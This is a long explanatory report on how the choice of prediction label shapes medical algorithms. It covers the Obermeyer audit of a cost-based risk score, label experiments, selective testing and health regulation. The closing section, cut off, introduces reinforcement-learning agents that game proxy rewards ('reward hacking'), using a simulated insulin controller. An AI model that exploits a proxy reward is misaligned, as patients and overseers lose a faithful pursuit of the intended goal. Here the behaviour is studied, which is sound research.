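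The algorithm predicted costs almost equally well for Black and White patients. Care for Black patients cost 3 or 4 percent more than care for White patients with similar scores, so the algorithm slightly underestimated their costs. The difference in health was much larger, with Black patients having 26 percent more chronic conditions than White patients at the cut-off for automatic identification.

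Black patients also had worse test results than White patients with the same score. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mm Hg higher and their HbA1c 0.6 percentage points higher, and they had worse kidney function, more severe anaemia and higher cholesterol. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that the HbA1c difference alone would correspond to a 30 percent difference in deaths. That may be too high, because diabetes researchers before ACCORD estimated 14 percent fewer deaths for each point of HbA1c, which would make the difference about 9 percent. HbA1c is a safer guide here than it was in ACCORD, because the audit used it to compare how ill people were and not to judge a treatment.

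Black patients had slightly higher scores than White patients on average, at the 52nd percentile compared with the 50th. The gap should have been larger, because Black patients had an average of 1.9 chronic conditions, compared with 1.2 among White patients. Comparing only the average scores would not have revealed this problem, and might have suggested that the algorithm slightly favoured Black patients.

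Black patients' scores were too low because the hospital and other providers had spent less on them than on equally ill White patients. Among people with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. The gap fell to $1,144 when Obermeyer and colleagues compared people with the same conditions, so more than a third of the original gap came from differences in which illnesses people had, and the rest from lower spending on the same illnesses. Even the smaller figure may understate the shortfall, because it does not account for how severe each illness was, and Black patients tended to have more severe diabetes and hypertension.

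The kind of care differed too. Black patients had lower costs for specialists and inpatient surgery, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. This pattern would make sense if they were getting less care early in an illness and more once it became serious.

Lack of insurance cannot explain the difference, since everyone in the study was insured. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients may have trouble getting transport, childcare or time off work, and that discrimination and mistrust of doctors may also contribute. They cite a trial in which Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor were more likely to accept recommended preventive care than those assigned to a White doctor. The audit does not show how much each factor contributed.

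Inspecting the algorithm's inputs would not have revealed this problem. *Beyond Model Interpretability* (2024) points out that a standard explanation of the model would probably show that cost is important, but not that unequal access to care makes cost a misleading measure of health need.

### Swapping patients at the cut-off

To estimate how many Black patients were missing out on the programme, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated one without the gap in health between Black and White patients at the cut-off. They compared a White patient just above the cut-off with a Black patient just below it, and swapped the two if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the next Black and White patients were equally ill. With the cut-off at the 97th percentile, the swaps raised the Black share of patients above it from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

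In slides on the same research, Mullainathan gives 36.1 percent for what appears to be the same simulation, without explaining the difference. The Black share at least doubles in both versions, but the size of the increase may depend on details of the data or method.

The simulation never replaces a healthier White patient with a sicker White patient, so 46.5 percent is not an estimate of the share of places that Black patients would get if the programme took the sickest people. Suppose a programme has ten places. Four go to White patients with six conditions each, four to White patients with two each, and two to Black patients with six each. Just below the cut-off are 16 people with five conditions each, 4 of them Black and 12 White.

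In the simulation, the four Black patients would take the places of the four healthiest White patients, raising the Black share from 20 to 60 percent. A programme that ignored race and chose only the sickest people would fill those four places from all 16 candidates. On average, one place would go to a Black patient, and the Black share would be 30 percent.

### Training on a different label

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three algorithms of their own with the same method but different labels. The first predicted total cost, as the commercial algorithm did. The second predicted avoidable cost, which they defined as the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays. The third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would be active during the year. The researchers excluded race from the inputs, trained the algorithms on a random two-thirds of the data and tested them on the rest.

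The table describes the 3 percent of patients whom each algorithm scored highest.

| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

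Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. Obermeyer and colleagues describe the algorithms' performance as otherwise similar, which slightly understates the difference in total cost. Compared with the patients chosen by predicted total cost, those chosen by the chronic-conditions algorithm accounted for about a quarter less of total cost, but 41 percent more of the chronic conditions and almost the same share of avoidable costs.

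The result for avoidable cost is important because the original label could be defended by saying that the hospital wanted to save money. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that saving money was part of the programme's purpose and call the choice of cost reasonable. *Beyond Model Interpretability* criticises the choice more harshly, as a fundamental misunderstanding of how costs relate to needs.

Even for saving money, total cost was probably not the best label. According to evidence Obermeyer and colleagues cite, these programmes work mainly by preventing the crises that put people in hospital, while increasing spending on primary care and help at home. A manager who cared only about money would therefore want to find patients with high avoidable costs. The algorithm trained to predict avoidable costs found more of them than the algorithms trained on other labels, and its top group was 21.0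 percent Black, compared with 14.1 percent for the algorithm trained on total cost.

The figures of 26.7 and 46.5 percent come from different exercises, so they are not competing estimates of a fair share. Obermeyer and colleagues got 26.7 percent by training an algorithm that a hospital could use, with only the previous year's data as inputs. It ranked everyone by predicted illness, regardless of race. They got 46.5 percent by using the number of conditions that patients turned out to have, which nobody could know in advance, and by making swaps only between White and Black patients.

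The swapping simulation also had a different starting point, the commercial algorithm's top group, which was 17.7 percent Black. The comparison between 14.1 and 26.7 percent shows the effect of the label more clearly, because those two algorithms had the same kind of training and the same test patients.

### Whether doctors corrected the scores

The algorithm did not make the final decision about who joined the programme. The cut-off for automatic identification was the top 3 percent, but only 1.3 percent of the yearly patient records belonged to people enrolled in the programme. Doctors could recommend patients with lower scores, and enrolment also depended on practical matters such as which clinic patients attended and whether they lived in a nursing home.

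Doctors could have corrected part of the bias if they had noticed that some of their Black patients were sicker than their scores suggested. Obermeyer and colleagues checked whether they did by comparing actual enrolment with four simulated ways of filling the same number of places.

| How the places are filled | Black patients | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
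| Actual enrolment | 19.2% | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| At random, keeping the enrolment rate at each score | 18.3% | 4.4% | 3.4% |
| Most predicted conditions, keeping the enrolment rate at each score | 26.9% | 4.4% | 6.4% |
| Highest predicted cost overall | 17.2% | 10.0% | 4.7% |
| Most predicted conditions overall | 29.2% | 6.7% | 7.6% |

Black people made up 19.2 percent of those enrolled, compared with 18.3 percent if the hospital had picked at random among people with similar scores. Obermeyer and colleagues interpret this as a small correction by doctors, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance ($P=0.83$). The people enrolled also had no more chronic conditions than a random selection would have had.

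Doctors may have considered factors the table does not measure. For example, a doctor might reasonably pass over a very sick patient who already has good support and choose a healthier one who keeps missing appointments. Some people enrolled in the simulations may also have been ineligible or unwilling to join. Still, the scores, doctors' decisions and eligibility rules together left out many sick people. Choosing patients by predicted conditions would have covered more than twice as much recorded illness with the same number of places.

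### Optum's replication and its reply

Obermeyer and colleagues had no contact with the manufacturer until they finished their analysis. When they shared the results, the company repeated the analysis on its own national data on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. The company found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores.

The company's analysis is the strongest confirmation of the audit, because the company had no incentive to find a fault in its product and used data on far more patients, from across the country. But the total is hard to convert into a difference per patient because it depends on the number of Black patients in the data.

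The researchers and the company then kept the algorithm's inputs and training process but changed the label to an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost. The excess fell by 84 percent, to 7,758 conditions. This figure applies to one measure of bias and to the combined index, not to the chronic-conditions label in the earlier experiments, though news reports often described it simply as an 84 percent reduction in bias.

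In public, Optum was more critical. In a statement quoted in Morse's *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm*, the company thanked the researchers for confirming that its model was "highly predictive of cost", but called their conclusions, and the way the hospital had used the model, "misleading". Optum said the cost model was just one of many pieces of information meant to guide the selection of patients, and the most important was the doctor's knowledge of the individual.

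The dispute was about using the model to choose patients, not about whether it predicted cost well. Optum's point about doctors fairly describes how the tool was supposed to work, but at this hospital their judgement made little difference to who got a place. UnitedHealth also told the Star Tribune that Impact Pro uses more than 600 clinical measures to find gaps in patients' care. The audit did not test that feature, and a hospital that relied on it more might have chosen its patients differently.

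If the hospital misused the cost model, it shares the responsibility, because it chose to identify the top 3 percent of patients automatically by cost score. But ranking patients by predicted cost was normal in the industry.

Shortly after the study appeared, New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth, asking it to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or to stop using it. In December 2019, US senators Cory Booker and Ron Wyden sent letters about bias in health algorithms to federal agencies and insurers (Becker's Hospital Review, *Booker calls on CMS, UnitedHealth, BCBS & more to address bias*).

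When they published the audit, Obermeyer and colleagues were working with the manufacturer without pay and hoped to introduce a better label in a future version. The 84 percent reduction came from an experiment during that work, not from a version hospitals had already adopted, and it cannot show how Impact Pro ranked patients in later years.

### Later checks of the result

Obermeyer and colleagues could not publish their patients' records, so they released synthetic data, which are artificial records that imitate the statistical patterns in the real ones. Other researchers have used these data to look more closely at where the score went wrong.

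*Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* describes a re-audit by Modenesi, Chen and colleagues of 48,784 synthetic patient-years. They first converted the commercial score into a predicted number of chronic conditions. The average prediction was 1.35 conditions, close to the observed average of 1.36. They then divided the patients into five groups with similar medical histories and checked the predictions within each group.

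Large errors in opposite directions offset each other in the overall average. In a group with high blood pressure and many earlier conditions, which made up a third of the data, the score predicted 0.78 too few conditions per patient. In the four healthier groups, it predicted 0.19 to 0.72 too many. The biggest overestimate was for people who had not had routine laboratory tests but had relatively high earlier costs. They averaged 0.20 conditions, but the score predicted 0.92.

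Modenesi and colleagues could then separate two reasons for the racial gap. Across all patients, the score underestimated Black patients' conditions by 0.65 more than White patients'. Part of this gap arose because Black patients were more likely to be in the group with high blood pressure and many earlier conditions (49 percent of Black patient-years, compared with 33 percent of White patient-years), where the score was too low for both races. Within that group, the score still underestimated Black patients' conditions by 0.61 more than White patients' (95 percent interval 0.31 to 0.92).

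The cost score also failed many sick White patients, whom the swapping simulation leaves out. A better health label would help them too. Modenesi and colleagues trained two similar models, one on cost and one on the number of conditions. The racial gap was 0.47 conditions smaller with the health label (0.35 to 0.58), although a gap of 0.13 remained overall.

They also found a difference between the sexes, which an audit of race alone would have missed. Their cost-trained model overestimated women's number of conditions by 0.73 more than men's. This would happen if women have higher costs than men with the same number of conditions, in which case a programme that selects by cost would tend to overlook sick men. The difference was only 0.11 for the commercial score, and they detected none for the health-trained model.

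*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) examines the choice of label differently, using a measure called AEq that is based on how easily a model can learn the patterns in each group's data. Among patients with the highest predicted total costs, AEq differed between Black and White patients by 0.47 (0.36 to 0.52). Among those with the most predicted chronic conditions, the difference was small enough that it could have been due to chance (−0.04 to 0.16). However, among patients at lower risk, AEq differed between Black and White patients with either label.

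These reanalyses are useful checks of the method, but they are not independent replications. The synthetic records came from the same hospital and years as the original audit, and so did the data that Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used to compare models with more and fewer inputs. If the hospital's records of illness were misleading, all the reanalyses would tend to reproduce the error.

The 2019 analysis of the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey, a nationally representative American survey, provides more independent evidence. The researchers trained models to predict who would have high medical expenses and found a similar racial bias. Simple statistical corrections reduced the difference in health between Black and White people in the top tenth of predictions. This suggests that the problem was not limited to one hospital or one company's software, although the models were the researchers'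 own and not commercial products.

### How well the audit measured need

A count of chronic conditions is an imperfect measure of health. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) suggests using this count instead of cost, but warns that diagnosis codes exist mainly for billing and may misclassify patients.

In the hospital's data, Black patients were sicker than White patients but had fewer outpatient visits (4.3 a year, compared with 4.9), so doctors had fewer routine opportunities to find something wrong. If that led to missed diagnoses, the audit probably underestimated the difference in health. For example, if the records included every condition in White patients but only 90 percent of those in Black patients, the 4.8 conditions recorded for Black patients at the 97th percentile would correspond to about 5.3 real ones. The gap with White patients would then be 1.5 conditions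 instead of 1.

An algorithm trained to predict diagnoses would have the same problem. The 26.7 percent in the label experiments is therefore the Black share under a better label, and a perfect measure of need might give a different share.

The laboratory results and blood pressure readings are somewhat reassuring because they do not depend on billing codes. But doctors do not test everyone, and if they tended to test Black patients only when those patients seemed ill, the averages would exaggerate the difference in health. This is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because blood pressure is measured routinely and all five types of result differed in the same direction.

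A simple count also gives every condition equal weight. A patient with well-controlled high blood pressure, mild arthritis and an underactive thyroid has three conditions, but probably needs less help than someone with severe heart failure alone. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that there is no single precise way to measure health. They looked at several measures partly for this reason, but their label experiments and enrolment simulation depend on the count.

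The audit covered only insured Black and White patients at one hospital, and White patients outnumbered Black patients seven to one. Marzyeh Ghassemi, a computer scientist who was not involved in the research, told Scientific American that the imbalance was not a problem because it reflected the data that exist. The Black sample was large enough for the main comparisons, and the difference in conditions at the 97th percentile was very unlikely to be due to chance ($P<0.001$). The audit did not test whether uninsured people or other ethnic groups face a gap of the same size.

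### Need and benefit

Obermeyer and colleagues wrote that finding the patients who would benefit most from the programme is a causal problem, and that health systems avoid it by assuming that the neediest patients benefit most. They made the same assumption in their audit. They showed that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score, but not that Black patients would have benefited more from the programme.

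The researchers tested the scores against patients' health during the year, so they ran several checks to rule out a large effect of the programme itself on the health measures they used. But if a place in the programme has little effect on someone's blood pressure or HbA1c within a year, the harm from being left out must come later or take another form, such as avoidable hospital stays. That is plausible, since these programmes are meant to prevent crises, but the audit did not measure such harm.

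Obermeyer and colleagues, and the manufacturer in its national replication, tested the new labels by working out which patients each algorithm would have selected and how ill their records showed them to be. They did not enrol anyone in the programme using the new labels. The results are good evidence that a different label would give more places to sicker people. To find out whether those people would then spend less time in hospital or live longer, a health system would have to enrol patients by the new score and compare their outcomes with those of similar patients selected by cost.

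## Other labels taken from medical records, and ways to check them

A diagnosis describes illness more directly than a bill does, but it is still an imperfect label. It enters the record only after a patient has gone to a doctor and the doctor has suspected the disease, ordered a test and written down the result. Equally ill patients can differ at any of these steps, and a model trained on the diagnosis learns those differences along with the disease.

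### Stroke diagnoses

In an early example from 2017, Mullainathan and Obermeyer used a logistic regression (a simple statistical model) to predict stroke diagnoses from data on 177,825 emergency visits. The model relied partly on signs of heavy health care use, such as the sinusitis and colon cancer screening mentioned earlier. The label depends on having a stroke, seeking care and getting a diagnosis, so the model partly predicts who seeks care.

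Suppose 1 percent of people in each of two groups have a stroke, and doctors diagnose 90 percent of the strokes in one group and 70 percent in the other. A model that predicts diagnosed strokes perfectly would put the groups' risks at 0.9 and 0.7 percent. If a hospital offered extra care to the people with the highest scores, it would favour the group whose strokes doctors diagnose more often. A more powerful model than the 2017 regression would have the same problem.

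Doctors seem to miss strokes more often in women and minorities. The neurologist David Newman-Toker and his colleagues studied the records of nearly 200,000 American stroke patients from 2008 and 2009. KALW (2014) reported that nearly 13 percent had visited an emergency department in the 30 days before their admission, and that doctors may be up to 30 percent more likely to overlook a stroke in women and minorities.

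Some of those earlier visits had nothing to do with the stroke. A person might come in with back pain and happen to have a stroke two weeks later. *Missed diagnosis of stroke in the emergency department* therefore treats the broad count as an upper limit, and calls a stroke "probably" missed only if the hospital sent the patient home with a diagnosis related to dizziness or headache, which strokes commonly cause.

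*Disparate Treatment and Outcomes in Emergency Departments* (Philip and Ozkaya, 2024), a working paper on Florida, found that doctors were about twice as likely to miss a stroke in Black patients as in other patients. Most of the difference arose because doctors tested Black patients less often. If a model were trained on the original diagnoses, many of the patients with missed strokes would be labeled healthy.

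### Sepsis alerts

Sepsis is organ damage caused by the body's response to an infection, and no single test detects it. Researchers who look for it in hospital records usually require signs of organ failure and signs that a doctor suspected infection, such as an order for antibiotics and a blood culture. Even a very ill patient does not count as a case if nobody suspected infection.

A doctor's suspicion can also enter a model through its inputs. If a model uses orders for blood cultures, it can predict sepsis from a sign that a doctor is already looking for it. Its predictions will be accurate, but they will come too late to be much use.

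The best-known example is the Epic Sepsis Model, from a company whose record-keeping software many American hospitals use. *RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) cites an independent evaluation from 2021 that covered 38,455 hospital stays. The model missed 67 percent of sepsis cases, despite generating alerts in 18 percent of all stays. Its AUC was 0.63. This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

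Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, used 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital to test whether the model flagged sepsis before doctors suspected it. The AUC was 0.62 when they counted every score from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47 when they also left out scores from after doctors had begun to test for sepsis or treat it, which suggests that most of the model's apparent early warning came after doctors already suspected sepsis.

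Epic revised the model in 2022 and 2023, so these figures describe an old version. Hospitals can test any newer alert the same way, by counting only the scores that came before a doctor's first order.

### Knee pain reported by patients

Many medical models, including some that read eye photographs, ECGs (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) and tissue slides, learn directly from doctors' judgements. Obermeyer (2023) argues that such models automate human judgement and will spread its problems more widely. He would rather train them on what happens to patients.

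Knee X-rays allow a direct comparison of the two approaches. Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than White patients, even when radiologists give their X-rays the same arthritis grade. The extra pain might come from outside the knee, for example from stress. The standard grading system might also miss damage that causes pain, because it is based on decades-old studies of White British populations.

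In 2021 the computer scientist Emma Pierson and her colleagues trained a neural network to predict each patient's reported pain from the X-ray alone. They used 25,049 X-rays from 2,877 people and tested the network on 11,320 X-rays from another 1,295 people. On a 100-point scale, Black patients' pain scores were 10.6 points worse on average. The gap was 9.7 points between patients with the same radiologist's grade, but only 6.1 points between patients with the same score from the network. The grade accounted for 9 percent of the gap (95 percent interval 3 to 16 percent) and the network's score for 43 percent (33 to 56 percent).

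The label, reported pain, depends on mood, sleep and much else besides the knee. The network was given only the X-ray, so influences that leave no trace in the image average out. However, an X-ray may reveal a patient's race, so the network could have learned to predict more pain for Black patients without finding any damage in their knees.

The researchers checked for this and found that the network still predicted pain among patients of the same race. They got stronger evidence by training the network without any Black patients, so that it could not learn a link between being Black and pain. Its score still explained about a fifth of the gap, 2.3 times as much as the radiologists' grade did. With equally large training sets that included Black patients, the score explained an average of 4.9 times as much as the grade. Some of that improvement could come from recognising race, but it could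 also come from learning kinds of damage that are more common in Black patients.

The choice of label could affect who gets a new knee. If surgeons considered only knees with both severe pain and severe damage, 11 percent of Black patients' knees would qualify under the radiologist's grade. Under the network's score, with the same number of knees counted as severely damaged, 22 percent would qualify. Nobody has shown that these additional patients would benefit from surgery, and the researchers could not tell which features of the knee the network was using.

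According to slides on the study from the National Academies, every hospital has X-rays with a radiologist's interpretation on file, but X-rays linked to patients' own accounts of their pain are much harder to find.

### Selective labels in heart attack prediction

Some labels, called selective labels, are accurate but exist only for patients whom a doctor chose to test. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* studies them in acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart muscle. Doctors confirm the condition by catheterisation, which involves threading a tube into the heart's arteries to look for a blockage. In the study's emergency records, 2,437 visits led to catheterisation within ten days, and 65,854 led to neither catheterisation nor a stress test.

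An ECG shows some heart attacks clearly but can look normal in others. It can also look normal in unstable angina, in which the heart is short of blood but a blood test finds no damaged muscle. When the ECG looks normal, a doctor orders catheterisation only if something else is worrying, such as the patient's symptoms. A model given only the ECG has no information about those symptoms.

Take all patients with the same ECG, $x$. Let $\pi$ be the share who have disease that the ECG cannot show. Doctors test a fraction $a(x)$ of these patients and a fraction $b(x)$ of the rest. Among the patients who get tested, the odds of hidden disease are

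$$\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times\frac{a(x)}{b(x)}.$$

If $a(x)$ is much larger than $b(x)$, as it will be for a normal ECG, hidden disease is far more common among tested patients than among patients in general.

In an invented example, 1,000 patients have a normal ECG and 1,000 have an abnormal one. Hidden disease, which the ECG cannot detect, affects 10 percent of each group. Detectable disease affects another 2 percent of patients with a normal ECG and another 20 percent of those with an abnormal one. Doctors test 90 percent of patients with an abnormal ECG. Among patients with a normal ECG, they test 90 percent of those with hidden disease, whose symptoms are alarming, and 5 percent of the others.

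| | Disease among patients with a normal ECG | Disease among patients with an abnormal ECG |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 120 of 1,000 (12%) | 300 of 1,000 (30%) |
| Tested | 91 of 135 (67%) | 270 of 900 (30%) |
| Not tested | 29 of 865 (3%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |

A model trained on the tested patients will predict a higher risk for those with a normal ECG than for those with an abnormal one. This is true of the tested patients, so if the developers check the model on some they had set aside, as they normally would, its predicted risks will be exactly right. More data from tested patients would only make the developers more confident. But the model ranks untested patients in the reverse order of their actual risk, and they are the ones for whom a warning would be most useful.

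The researchers found the same reversal in a simulation in which the scores were perfect for tested patients. When testing was as selective as the simulation allowed, the AUC among untested patients fell below 0.5 once the ECG could not reveal about 35 to 40 percent of cases, and it was 0.38 when the ECG could not reveal 70 percent. Random testing did not cause a reversal.

They then trained three ECG models on the real catheterised patients. The label was whether the patient had a stent or bypass operation within ten days. Among catheterised patients, the AUC was between 0.74 and 0.77. Untested patients had no catheterisation result, so the researchers checked whether the scores predicted a serious cardiovascular event in the following 30 days. The AUC for these patients was between 0.38 and 0.48, so those who had an event tended to have lower scores than those who did not.

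In a further experiment, the researchers changed the label. They trained models on ECGs from a hospital in Chongqing, China, where all 18,909 patients had had their coronary arteries examined, and then applied the models to the American patients.

| Label used in training | AUC for stent or bypass, catheterised patients | AUC for serious events, untested patients |
|---|---|---|
| Any acute coronary syndrome | 0.69 | 0.52 |
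| Heart attack with a blocked artery | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Unstable angina | 0.49 | 0.31 |

Developers who compared these labels only on catheterised patients would have chosen the broadest one, which was almost useless for everyone else. The blocked-artery label did much better among untested patients, where 2.7 percent of the tenth with the lowest scores had a serious event, compared with 30.5 percent of the tenth with the highest.

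The unstable angina result has a simpler possible explanation than selective testing. In the Chongqing data, no patient labelled with unstable angina was also labelled with a heart attack, so every heart attack counted as a negative example. A model could learn that clear signs of a heart attack mean a low chance of angina, and so give low scores to people in serious danger. Among catheterised patients too, the angina model tended to score those who had serious events lower than those who did not (AUC 0.40).

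Serious events are also an imperfect sign of a missed coronary blockage. Some untested patients may have been too frail for catheterisation, or may have had an event caused by another illness. The study shows convincingly that models that do well in tested patients can rank untested patients badly, but it is less certain how much of the failure came from hidden disease and selective testing.

Statisticians often try to correct for selection by giving more weight to tested patients who resemble untested ones. In the simulation, weights based on the ECG alone left the AUC at 0.38. It rose to 0.64 when the weights also reflected the other information that had prompted doctors to test, but hospitals rarely record all of that information. Training only on disease that the ECG can show also gave an AUC of 0.64. However, such a model isn't trained to find disease that the ECG can't show, so doctors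 would still need symptoms and blood tests to find those patients.

Selection can affect inputs as well as labels. *Selection and Collider Restriction Bias Due to Predictor Availability in Prognostic Models* (Delord, 2026) uses the example of an equation that predicts kidney failure partly from the amount of protein in the urine. In a review of 59 studies covering more than 3 million patients with chronic kidney disease, only 47 percent had been tested for urine protein. Doctors tend to order the test when another kidney test gets worse or when a patient seems to be at high risk for another reason, such as diabetes. Developers who use only complete records therefore study a group that seems to be at unusually high risk, and may get the relationship between each measurement and kidney failure wrong.

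### Naming the ideal target

Obermeyer and his colleagues drew on their cost audit to write the *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021), a set of instructions for health organisations. It tells an organisation to list the algorithms it uses and write down what each one should predict and what it actually predicts. The organisation then compares the two across groups of patients, and retrains or stops using any algorithm that fails.

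To name the ideal target, developers can ask what they would measure if cost and risk to patients were no obstacle.

| Purpose | Recorded label | Ideal measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Find people likely to have a stroke | Stroke diagnosis | Regular brain scans for everyone |
| Warn of sepsis early | Organ failure plus orders for cultures and antibiotics | Frequent tests for infection and organ damage in every patient |
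| Grade knee damage | Radiologist's grade | All damage that causes pain or disability |
| Find blocked heart arteries | Stent or bypass after catheterisation | Catheterisation of everyone who might have a blockage |

This exercise takes almost no effort, and it would have exposed the difference between cost and need. But it cannot show how large a difference is or whom it affects. A target can also be medically right and still be a poor label for a particular model. Emergency doctors want to detect acute coronary syndrome, but in the ECG study, the model trained on the narrower blocked-artery label ranked untested patients far better.

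### Comparing groups and retraining

The comparison across groups needs a measurement that is closer to the ideal target than the label is, such as chronic conditions in the cost audit. If that measurement has the same flaw as the label, the comparison will be falsely reassuring. For example, a developer might check a stroke model against diagnoses from another hospital. If both hospitals miss strokes in the same kinds of patient, the model will look fair.

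Comparing a model's performance across groups also misses problems in any group that isn't examined, and the results are imprecise when groups are small. When Bellibatlu and colleagues tested a heart disease model on a 2024 American health survey, two racial groups had only about 14 and 26 people in the test data. The highest and lowest AUCs among the groups differed by 0.33, with a confidence interval of 0.25 to 0.72.

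Developers can see how much the choice of label matters by retraining the model on another label and keeping everything else the same. But they can only try labels they have, and these may share a flaw. Replacing "stroke diagnosis" with "admission for stroke", for example, would still leave out people who never went to hospital. The ECG results also show that developers can choose the wrong label if they compare labels only on tested patients.

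### A measure of need independent of the label

RISED is a set of tests that Bellibatlu and colleagues designed for hospitals to run before they start using a model. One part compares the model's scores with a separate measure of patients' need. This measure must meet three conditions. It must not be derived from the training label or the data used to construct it. A clinician must be able to defend it as a measure of need, not of how much care people use. It must also come from outside the data fed to the model. Their examples include severity scores that nurses record when patients arrive, and deaths after discharge taken from linked records.

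They want the rank correlation between scores and need to be at least 0.70. They also calculate, for each group $g$,

$$\Delta_g=\bar{s}_g-\bar{c}_g,$$

where $\bar{s}_g$ is the group's average score and $\bar{c}_g$ its average need, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A difference below −0.10 is meant to show that the model underestimates the group's need.

That difference is hard to interpret when the two scales measure different things. A score of 0.3 might mean a 30 percent chance of returning to hospital, while a need of 0.3 might mean 3 out of 10 possible illnesses, and there is no reason to expect the two to be equal. It is safer to compare the need of patients from different groups who have the same score, as the cost audit did.

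The correlation depends heavily on which measure of need the tester picks.

| Data | Correlation when the training label stands for need | Correlation with another measure |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 artificial patients | 0.73 | 0.60 (score for other illnesses) |
| 99,492 hospital stays by people with diabetes | 0.15 | 0.76 (number of inpatient stays) |
| 2023 health survey, 27,114 adults | 0.37 | 0.72 (self-rated health) |
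| 2021–2023 health survey, 4,096 adults | 0.54 | 0.83 (HbA1c) |

Choosing a different measure moves the result across the 0.70 line in every row. None of the alternatives meets the three conditions, because each was an input to the model or was calculated from its inputs. Some of the agreement is therefore circular, as Bellibatlu and colleagues acknowledge. They have shown why an independent measure is needed but have not yet tested a model against one.

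For this reason they use the comparison with need as a prompt to find better data and don't count it toward the overall pass or fail, so a model that predicts the wrong quantity could still pass. Even a measure that meets all three conditions can be biased. For example, if nurses underestimate pain in some patients, the severity scores they assign will underestimate those patients' need.

### Patients who have no label

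When the label exists only for tested patients, developers need other evidence about the rest. A doctor who declines to test a high-scoring patient may have seen something reassuring that is missing from the data, according to slides from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, so a disagreement between model and doctor is not enough to show an error. The slides recommend using later health outcomes to identify the actual errors. Newman-Toker did this by searching for stroke patients whom a hospital had recently sent home. Such searches miss patients who die at home or recover without returning, and may miss those who go to a hospital whose records are not linked.

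*Diagnosing Physician Error* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2022) also used chance differences in care. Doctors on some emergency shifts test more patients for heart attacks than doctors on others, and patients do not choose their shift. If similar patients do better on shifts with more testing, doctors on the other shifts are probably testing too few. The paper found that doctors tested too many low-risk patients and too few high-risk ones, partly because they gave too much weight to obvious signs such as chest pain. The method works only if patients are alike from shift to shift and busy or cautious shifts do not differ in other ways that affect patients' health.

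The most reliable solution is to test a random sample of the patients whom doctors would not have tested. This is realistic for a urine test but would be much harder to justify for catheterisation, which is invasive and carries some risk.

### Legal duties on health algorithms

American law addresses the effects of these tools more directly than the choice of label. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, and a 2024 rule from the US Department of Health and Human Services applies the ban to tools that support decisions about patient care. Since May 2025 the rule has also required hospitals and other covered organisations to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them.

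Whether the duty to look for problems applies depends on a tool's inputs, whatever label it predicts. The cost-based algorithm left out race but used age and sex, so the duty would apply to a hospital using it today. A tool that predicted cost from diagnoses and past bills alone would not trigger the duty, although the general ban on discrimination would still apply. The rule does not require anyone to ask whether cost is the right thing to predict.

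A separate 2024 rule, HTI-1, requires decision-support tools to show clinicians their inputs, logic and performance in different groups, according to Bellibatlu and colleagues. It applies to companies that sell certified health-record software, which must also disclose what a predictive tool's output represents. A manager who reads that a "risk score" predicts total cost can at least ask whether cost is the right measure for the programme. But a company can comply by measuring performance against the same flawed label it used for training. In December 2025 the department proposed removing these disclosure requirements, so they may no longer apply.

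The European Union's AI Act comes closest to regulating the label itself. Developers of systems it classes as high-risk must examine their data for possible biases and state their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure and represent. That cost represents need is one such assumption. The Act does not require developers to test these assumptions against an independent measure. Its high-risk category includes many medical devices and emergency triage systems, but it might not include a program that only ranks patients for extra help.

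An amending law has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

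## Simulated treatment policies and medical models trained on proxy rewards

Unlike the cost algorithm, some medical programs choose treatments or write advice, and developers train them by trial and error to raise a score. These programs can engage in specification gaming in the narrower sense, because they can find unintended ways to score well.

The training method is called reinforcement learning. At each step the program, or agent, observes the patient's state, such as the current glucose level, and takes an action, such as giving a dose of insulin. It then receives a reward, a number that the designers calculate from the state and the action. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, and training adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward. Researchers usually call specification gaming by such an agent "reward hacking".

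### Insulin for a simulated patient

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control* (2020) describes an agent that controls insulin for a simulated person with type 1 diabetes. At each step the agent loses points based on a risk score that penalises low glucose more heavily than high glucose, because low glucose can develop quickly. The simulation ends if glucose reaches a dangerous level, below 10 or above 1,000 mg/dL. Because the agent can only lose points, it may lose fewer if the simulation ends early, so the researchers added a penalty of 100,000 points for reaching those levels.

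Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) used this environment in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* to study what happens as agents become more capable. Every five minutes, their agent received the previous four hours of glucose readings and insulin doses and decided how much insulin to give. They trained neural networks of different sizes on a proxy reward, then scored the resulting policies on a "true" reward that they had not used in training.

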